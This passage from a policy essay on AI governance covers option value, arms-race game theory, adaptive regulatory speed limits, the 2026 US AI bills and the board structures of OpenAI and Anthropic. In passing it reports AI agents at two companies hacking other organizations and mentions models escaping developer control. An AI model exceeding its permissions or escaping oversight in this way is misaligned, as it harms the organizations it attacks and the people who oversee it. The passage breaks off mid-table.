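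Rideout leaves a government free to speed up, slow down or negotiate later, because it does not depend on coming first. It is weakest if takeoff is fast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and in many small steps, giving a country time to respond to each one. An anonymous review of the Rideout paper, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), objects that if AI rapidly improves itself, riding out the transition might only postpone a country's defeat. Resilience against foreign attack also does little to stop an American company from losing control of its own AI.

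Rideout could also close off the option of a moratorium. Mazarr's list of protective steps includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make them harder to attack but also much harder for treaty inspectors to find. A country that had done this thoroughly might no longer be able to join a moratorium that others would trust.

### Drexler's case against betting on victory

Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no country can be confident of winning such a race. Experts disagree about what even current AI systems can do, and automated research will make progress faster and less predictable. Countries also know little about what their rivals know. In 2023, investigators discovered that a Chinese hacking operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Superior technology also does not always win wars, since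 weapons often perform very differently in combat than in tests.

A country that did become confident of winning might be in even more danger, because its rival could conclude that it was about to lose everything and take extreme measures. Drexler's example is a nuclear explosion high above the coast, which could disable data centers for hundreds of kilometers inland without directly killing anyone.

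Drexler thinks the long run is easier to predict than the next few years. He expects AI to make secure software possible first, then ways for rivals to verify each other's weapons without revealing secrets, then vast manufacturing capacity, and finally defensive systems on a huge scale. Countries could compete for now and make a "late pivot" to cooperation once these tools exist. In the meantime, they could work together on verification methods and safety standards, which would help both sides even if the pivot never happened.

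This keeps cooperation possible without asking anyone to disarm first. But it assumes the rivals avoid disaster until the tools are ready, and the leader still wants to cooperate by then. Drexler says a very fast takeoff would shorten the sequence without changing its order, but governments would still have very little time to agree. He also says little about terrorists or misaligned AI, which could cause a catastrophe even if the great powers trusted each other.

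Drexler's strategy also conflicts with Mazarr's, because it depends on rivals being able to check each other's systems and Mazarr's would hide some of them. A government could reduce the conflict by protecting its data centers with stronger defenses and backup sites while keeping their locations open to inspection. It would then need inspectors who understand AI, which is another reason to hire them early.

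## Acting early or waiting to learn

A government with good inspectors still has to decide when to commit to a strategy. It may choose wrongly if it commits now, but its best option may be gone by the time it knows more.

### Option value

Economists worked out the case for waiting in 1974, in papers about environmental damage. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a society that could develop a wild area without yet knowing how much people would later value it. The society could preserve the land and still develop it later, but it could not reverse development. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner should count the loss of that later choice as a cost of development, even if the planner does not mind risk. The value of being able to choose later, with more knowledge, is called *option value*. Claude Henry showed independently that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average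 will approve irreversible projects too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings an expected profit of $600, so the usual advice would be to build. But a company that waits a year, and then builds only if the price has risen, has an expected profit of $773.

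Waiting makes sense here because the company cannot get its money back once it builds the factory, and it will soon know the price. If it could sell the factory for what it paid, it would have no reason to wait. If the price were going to stay just as uncertain, waiting would only lose a year's sales.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

A government can make two mistakes with AI that are hard to undo. It can pass a bad rule, which may last for decades because companies and agencies organize themselves around it, or it can let a dangerous technology spread.

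The usual advice to postpone irreversible steps therefore conflicts with itself. It favors postponing both the rule and the release of the technology, but if the government postpones the rule, developers will usually go ahead with the release.

Restricting AI too early is generally easier to reverse than restricting it too late. A legislature can repeal a law, even if slowly, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good reason to restrict the release of the most dangerous models early, but a much weaker reason to write detailed rules for everything else. Restrictions can also do permanent harm, for instance if they delay a treatment and patients die before it arrives.

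David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes are easy to detect and cheap to correct.

CFG, a Brussels think tank, warns in *The closing window for AI governance* that the window for shaping AI is "rapidly narrowing". But it also worries that Europe's AI Act and AI Office may be premature and could lock institutions into the wrong approach. The Act took over three years to pass, and CFG expects it to be hard to amend.

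Collingridge was writing about technologies that took decades to become entrenched. In a fast takeoff, the period when people understand AI's effects well enough to act and can still change them might last a few months.

### Working the example

Suppose the government in the eight-world example can commit now or wait to learn whether offense or defense has the advantage. If it acts now, it chooses cooperative development, which has an expected value of 45. If it knew the balance, it could expect 56.25. Assume that the delay reduces this by 5 points, to 51.25.

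The government gets this only if the choice is still open. While it waits, a rival might pull ahead, a developer might release a dangerous model, or voters might lose interest. A government that had waited passively would then have to live with whatever others had decided, an outcome scored at 30 in this example, while one that had adopted the hedge as it waited would still have it, with an average score of 44.375. The 5 and the 30 are assumptions, like the rest of the scores.

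If p is the probability that the window stays open, the expected values are:

Passive waiting = 51.25p + 30(1 − p)

Waiting with the hedge = 51.25p + 44.375(1 − p)

Passive waiting beats acting now only if p is above 71 percent. If waiting is combined with the hedge, the threshold falls to 9 percent. The table shows how these thresholds change with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Passive waiting needs | Waiting with the hedge needs |
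|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 9% |
| Delay costs 10 points, not 5 | 92% | 33% |
| A closed window leaves the passive government 40 points, not 30 | 44% | 9% |
| The test of the balance is right only 80% of the time | 91% | 29% |

If the delay loses more than 11.25 points, or the test is right only 60 percent of the time, the government should act now even if the window is certain to stay open.

The hedge does well here because it averages only 0.625 points less than cooperative development. If it averaged 40, waiting with it would be worthwhile only with at least a 44 percent chance that the window stays open.

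These calculations also assume that the window is equally likely to close in every world, but a fast takeoff seems the most likely thing to close it. If the window closes in all four worlds with a fast takeoff and stays open in the four with a slow one, waiting with the hedge is worth 50.6 points, compared with 47.8 if the window closes half the time at random. The government can then choose in the slow worlds, where a good choice gains the most, and it holds the hedge in the fast worlds, where the hedge does better than cooperative development.

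In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) makes a similar comparison for companies adopting AI. A company can install a full system now, wait, or pay for a small pilot that teaches its staff how to use the technology. The pilot beats passive waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. The equivalent for a government is to train inspectors and run tests before committing to a strategy. Tewari's model leaves out competitors, so it cannot show what happens when someone else moves first.

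### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In the example so far, knowledge arrives with time. Some does, as when a side effect takes years to appear, but other facts emerge only when people build the technology or use it on a larger scale. A government that stops all development might therefore wait for years and learn little.

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study how to regulate a developer that learns things the regulator cannot see. They assume that the developer always wants to go further than the regulator would, perhaps because it bears only part of any harm. They also assume that development is irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb cannot unlearn it.

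To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, suppose society gains 10 points from the next step in development if the technology is safe and loses 90 if it is harmful. The developer also gains 10 if the technology is safe, but loses only 10 if it is harmful. The developer will continue if it thinks the chance of safety is above 50 percent, but society can expect to benefit only if the chance is above 90 percent. At 70 percent, the developer expects to gain 4 points while society expects to lose 20.

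If bad news lowers the developer's estimate to 40 percent, it will stop, and society would want it to stop too. The regulator therefore has no reason to interfere with a developer that becomes cautious. The danger is "weak optimism", the paper's term for when the developer's estimate is high enough for it to continue but too low for society to want it to. This can easily happen with a technology whose harms are rare and extreme, because every year without a disaster makes it look safer.

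Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is a *hard quota*, under which the developer pays a fixed fee, works freely up to a set level and then has to stop. A steady tax on development works less well because the developer might stay just optimistic enough to keep paying it, leaving no limit on the possible loss to society. If the regulator is also learning, it should raise or lower the quota as its own beliefs change, but not raise it just because the developer has become more confident.

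*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds the passage of time. *Learning by doing* means scaling up a technology to discover its effects, which risks spreading something dangerous. *Learning by waiting* means holding the scale fixed until more is known, which delays the benefits. The regulator now sets an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the developer can scale up the technology in each period. The cap is based on how fast the regulator would scale it up if it were in charge and had only its own information.

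They prove in their first theorem that no system of taxes and limits gives society a better worst-case result than their speed limit, whatever the developer might learn and however its interests differ from society's within the range the model allows. This applies maximin to the developer's knowledge and motives, but the regulator still has to assign a probability to the technology being harmful. The speed limit does not guarantee a good result, and a regulator that knew how the developer was learning might do better on average with another policy.

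The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep its word. A government may announce a strict policy and later prefer a different one. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This is useful in a democracy, since today's legislature cannot bind the next one.

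Both results depend on a regulator that can measure the technology's level at all times and impose a penalty so large that nobody ever exceeds the cap. The regulator also wants what is best for society and faces only one developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They also think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from it. They wrote this before the summer of 2026, when AI agents at two leading companies hacked other organizations.

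Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how much it uses the technology. Slow adoption therefore does not slow this learning, and society should usually start slowly and speed up as it becomes more confident. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast, and a rule that treats every industry alike is usually not enough to correct this.

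The two approaches differ mainly in how much people can learn without scaling up. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology before its release, so Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits that case fairly well. It is harder to learn in a laboratory how millions of AI agents will behave together. A government could reasonably restrict the biological danger early and allow limited deployment of agents to learn how they interact.

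### When a rival may move first

No government can impose a speed limit on a foreign rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, argues that this removes most of the value of waiting. In the model, two sides compete to deploy human-level AI. Winning is worth V and deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. If second place is worth nothing, the expected results are:

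Moving first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Moving second = −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares them. Moving first is better whenever V is above I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With a deployment cost of 1 and a 50 percent chance of safety, the two thresholds are:

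| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Value at which racing starts | Value at which deployment breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |

Suppose winning is worth 8 points and a catastrophe means losing 10. The side that deploys first expects to lose 2 points, and the side that comes second expects to lose 5. Both therefore try to be first, although each would expect to do better if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A more destructive catastrophe widens this region but doesn't make either side more careful.

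In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that does not attack can expect to survive. The destruction from a war counts only against attacking and does not cancel out when the side compares attacking with waiting, so more destructive weapons deter attack more strongly.

A side that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra incentive to race, equal to the loss from a catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of being safe. If it gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's a 40 percent chance, and a catastrophe means losing 10 points, the extra incentive is worth 1 point. That offsets all the points it gives up to deploy, so it would race even for a worthless prize. If a catastrophe meant losing 100 points, the extra incentive would be ten times as strong. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, but at least one must be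 wrong.

Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change what each side stands to gain or lose. Governments could make developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. They could also agree to share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 10, the runner-up would need to receive about 45 percent of the prize to remove the pressure to deploy before deployment was worthwhile for the two sides combined.

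The argument's main weakness is that Tan compares only moving first with moving second. The harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect that comparison because Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway. If both sides might hold back, restraint could prevent the catastrophe, and that harm would matter to the choice.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, allow for that possibility. Two countries each choose a cautious pace or an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, and that a cautious country has a 25 percent chance of beating an accelerating one. One country's expected results are:

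| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, though they would get 60 each if both were cautious. If c is 30 and the rival is cautious, a country gets 60 by being cautious too and 50 by accelerating, so cooperation is stable. But if the rival accelerates, the country does better by accelerating, so a race is also stable.

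In the right-hand column, c appears in both cells, so it cancels, as it does in Tan's model. The two models agree about what to do once a rival is racing. Tan makes the same point, saying that the RAND model describes the situation before a race begins and his own describes a race already under way.

A country's decision therefore depends on how sure it can be that its rival is holding back. When c is 30, it should be cautious only if it is more than 67 percent sure. When c is 100, 20 percent is enough, so in this model a larger catastrophe does encourage restraint. Evidence that raises a government's confidence from 50 to 70 percent could change its decision when c is 30, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

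Other researchers also find room for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a "trust dilemma", in which each side would prefer to cooperate if it could rely on the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the most likely result of a single encounter, but that growing shared dangers could make cooperation possible.

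Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as human-level AI gets closer. In Abraham and colleagues' model, when countries choose repeatedly, cooperation is easier if human-level AI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the steady gains from cautious progress then matter more. Tan similarly expects good monitoring to calm the early stages of a race, but thinks it could set off a sprint near the end, when the side that is behind can see it is about to lose. Governments that want an agreement therefore have reason to seek one early, even if they would prefer to know more first.

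### Do policy windows really close?

People who want to act early often say that the political opportunity will not last. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such "policy windows" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing officials and others in Washington about health and transportation. A window opens when people see a pressing problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favorable. It may close because the crisis fades, the people in office change, or nobody had a proposal ready. It can also close because politicians have passed something and feel they have dealt with the problem, so a weak early law might prevent a stronger one.

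Technology law has examples of both acting too early and waiting too long. In 1986, Congress passed a law to protect the privacy of email. Storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their messages, so the law let investigators obtain a message without a warrant if it had been left on a company's server for more than 180 days. Twenty years later, people were keeping years of correspondence online. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

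Leaded gasoline shows the harm that delay can do. American companies began selling it in 1923, and several workers soon died from making the additive. A government committee found no good reason for a ban but asked for more research. For the next four decades, industry paid for most of that research. The government began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

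The email law might have done less damage if it had expired after ten years. On lead, the government waited passively and left the research to companies with an interest in the answer. If it had paid for independent studies in the 1920s, waiting a few years might have been reasonable.

The 2026 fight over a federal AI law is a more recent test. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials who had dismissed the dangers of AI began to talk about safety in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Some considered requiring licenses for leading models.

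In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have given the federal testing center, CAISI, $100 million a year and the power to write rules for safety plans and outside auditors. In return, it would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good without a narrower override.

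The time limit made the override easier to reverse, which preserved option value. But if the shorter forecasts are right, the most important decisions about AI could all be made within those three years.

In September, the Senate seemed about to act on AI safety. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also have overridden state laws. By September 29, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) noted that President Trump still opposed regulation.

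Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a danger. The bill would also override some state laws.

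Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the bill might make it legally even harder to stop a dangerous model. He also feared the bill could "slam" the policy window shut and prevent stronger regulation later, the risk Kingdon's account would predict. In June, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, Anthropic had asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one.

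Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are showing Congress what they want. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

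Congress still had a chance to legislate, and by December 4 it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would place government testers inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, which is close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit.

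Supporters of strict rules therefore have better options than they had in June or September, which means the delay has so far helped them. This is some evidence against the claim that Congress had to accept whatever it was offered. But none of the three bills has become law, and the political mood could change again before one does.

Even a bill that passes might come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, by which time Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have surpassed the best human AI researchers. The exception is that the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to halt a model by emergency order.

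## Founding a frontier AI company as a commitment

Private groups also have to decide whether to commit early. The largest commitment they can make is to found a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. Several groups have done this because they were worried about AI. In December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit laboratory that would do research without needing to make money. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2024, Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

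Some founders start frontier AI companies because they think AI is dangerous. They argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, that a careful company at the frontier makes the outcome better, and that the company can slow down or change course later. The last claim matters most to anyone trying to keep options open, because it implies that founding the company is reversible.

### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

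In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic described itself as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

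Critics object that even if AI may be coming anyway, a new company can bring it sooner by hiring researchers, attracting investment and giving its competitors a reason to hurry. The argument that others will build AI anyway can also be self-fulfilling, since each group that founds a company for this reason becomes one of the "others" for the next group. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and former OpenAI staff later co-founded both Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

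Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company leads and 10 percent if a careful one does (these numbers are invented). If a new careful company has a 30 percent chance of leading, it lowers the overall risk from 20 to 17 percent. But if the extra competition raises the risk by more than 3 percentage points whoever leads, founding the company does more harm than good.

Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and so is not fixed. He has also argued that authoritarian countries would continue developing AI if democratic ones stopped, and that nobody could persuade them to stop. His critics think governments could verify and enforce a mutual slowdown.

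The claim that AI is coming anyway is convincing if it means that one small group can't prevent it. If Anthropic's founders had not started the company in 2021, other companies would still have built large models. The claim is a much weaker argument against an international agreement, which would bind the other companies too.

### Does a careful company at the frontier help?

OpenAI's 2018 charter says that it has to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds the research reason that the company did its best safety work on its most capable models. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its competitors have to match its safety standards.

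There is some evidence for this, since the California and New York laws on safety plans resemble what leading developers were already doing. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had used its influence to support policies that "preserve optionality", including transparency laws and export controls on chips. It is harder to know how much of this would have happened if the same people had worked outside the frontier companies.

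The research argument is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2018. Outside researchers can now study open models that are only months behind the best closed ones, although they still cannot see how a leading company trains its newest systems.

Commercial success can also weaken a company's credibility. When Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Some insiders also doubt that the companies are in a race to the top. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). One possible reason, based on Tan's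 model, is that a developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has an extra incentive to race.

### Can the company change course later?

OpenAI's charter made an unusually specific promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

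Anthropic's recent position is more conditional. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but its other proposals depend on the whole industry taking part.

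A policy of slowing down only if rivals do is defensible, since a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. However, it changes the original argument. The company has a say in whether everyone slows down, but it has given up much of its freedom to act by itself. It also accumulates other commitments the longer it operates.

*Investors' money* usually comes first, because frontier research needs more than donors will give. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. In November its public offering raised a further $81.3 billion for the company and some existing shareholders. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that this was the largest public offering ever. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic,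 2026). Investors who pay that much expect years of rapid growth.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated mission. This gives them a legal defense if they sacrifice profit for safety, but does not oblige them to do so in any particular case. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance.

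*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Spread evenly over two decades, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

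A company could keep more freedom by renting computers for short periods, but it would pay more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing at a much higher price than under its long contracts, which was one of the main reasons it made an operating loss. Managers who want to cut costs will therefore tend to choose long contracts, which are the hardest to leave.

Anthropic could still pause despite the contracts. It had $131 billion on hand before the offering, which raised about $79 billion for the company before fees. Together these would cover $45 billion a year for more than four years without revenue, though the payments will probably be uneven and the company has other costs. It could also use idle training chips to serve customers or do safety research. But the contracts make a long pause expensive, and they give managers a reason to believe that one is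 unnecessary.

Anthropic also depends on *revenue* from customers who can leave if a rival offers a better model. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself. Anthropic's business plan depends on this step, which a careful company might most want to delay.

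*Staff equity* gives employees a reason to resist a halt, and events at OpenAI showed how much power they have. On November 17, 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to do so, and investors had no vote. But almost all the staff, many of whom were about to sell valuable shares, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had fired him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the firing. The board might have had more support if it had acted on clear evidence of danger, but a halt would also have cost the staff more than a change of chief executive.

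Employees can also push in the other direction. In July 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter, linked by Reece (2026), saying that society may need "the option to buy time". But they asked for a collective option, which is easier to support than a halt at one's own employer.

*Political interests* grow with the business. A company that has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing has a strong interest in rules that let it keep using the computers. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei himself calls the money "the trap", because AI is such a "glittering prize" that people find it very hard to restrain. Mowshowitz complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei also narrows the range of actions that people consider. If so, a safety-minded company could make a moratorium less likely even while lobbying sincerely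 for other safety laws.

A company's effect on its *rivals* is the hardest part of the commitment to undo. Anthropic had a working version of its Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google hurried to respond. Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most. A company that speeds up its competitors cannot slow them down by closing, and its former staff may go to work for them.

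Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid some of these pressures by having no products, and so no customers to lose. But it took $1 billion from investors in its first few months, and it still has competitors. A company without products also has less opportunity to start the commercial race to the top that Amodei describes.

### Which of OpenAI's promises survived

OpenAI has existed long enough for outsiders to compare its early promises with its later conduct.

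| Early promise | Made | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research free from the need for financial return | 2015 | Gone from the mission statement since 2024 |
| Control by a nonprofit | 2015 | Kept, in a new form |
| Stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI | 2018 | Dropped in April 2026 |
| A cap on investors' returns | 2019 | Ended with the 2025 restructuring |

OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap was meant to keep OpenAI from being tempted to chase unlimited profit and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI dropped the cap just as the possible profits were becoming enormous.

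The wording of the mission changed more gradually. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) notes that the word "safely" eventually disappeared. According to *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), this happened in 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. A shorter mission statement need not change how a company behaves, but it gives critics less to hold the company to. Euronews (2026) reported a more substantial change in April: OpenAI had dropped its promise to help a safer rival.

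OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company, although OpenAI had considered a plan that would have left it mainly giving out grants. Under the structure adopted in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove all of the business's directors. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

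This promise differs from the others mainly because someone outside the company could enforce it. State attorneys general oversee charities, so OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure. By contrast, the charter left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI to deserve help.

The committee's power has limits. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or a designated substitute ultimately decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to step in to stop a release that had been approved. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the foundation's directors are more independent. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano,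 who joined that board in September, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

### What Anthropic's structure protects

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic designed a structure meant to keep investors from taking control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, four of the seven directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, so public shareholders can never have more than 49.9 percent.

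The founders' vote comes from a single special share, so selling more stock does not dilute it. They would also keep it if they gave away most of their wealth, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The vote ends once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would still need years to replace them.

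This strongly protects the directors from shareholders. If they gave up $10 billion of revenue to delay a dangerous model, investors could sell their shares but could not vote them out. OpenAI's board had the same kind of protection in 2023 but still backed down over firing Sam Altman, because the staff could leave. No share structure can stop employees, customers or computing suppliers from putting pressure on a board.

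It is also unclear who would order a halt. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and replace directors, but replacing directors takes time. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

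The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarizing an American report, says the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the decision to an employee vote. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee. If employees side with the founders, the trust can count on only three of the seven board seats. This may be why Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule it.

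This check is defensible, because trustees who choose their own successors could also go astray. But it makes the trust weakest in a dispute where the founders and staff want to continue and the trustees want to stop.

The founders might also disagree with one another. If no majority of them agrees on how to use their 50.1 percent of the votes, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three against three over whether to pause, and the dispute carries into a board election. The public investors whom the structure was meant to restrain would then decide who filled the three seats.

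Outsiders cannot fully check the trust's rules. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) pointed out in October that the trust agreement was not public. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its members at the time of the filing were a global health leader, a former Federal Reserve chairman, the head of a security think tank and a physicist. They may be excellent judges of character and institutions, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

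The structure therefore protects the founders' freedom to put safety ahead of shareholders' wishes for as long as they want to. It protects much less against the founders' own mistakes, and not at all against competitors.

### The cost of a closed option

The eight-world example can show how much a planner's expected score falls when an option is lost. Suppose new frontier companies speed up the race and lobby so effectively that a moratorium is no longer possible. The table shows the expected score, with even odds on all three unknowns, depending on what the planner will learn before choosing. The last column shows the score if strategic advantage is the option lost instead.

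| What the planner will learn first | All options open | No moratorium | No strategic advantage |
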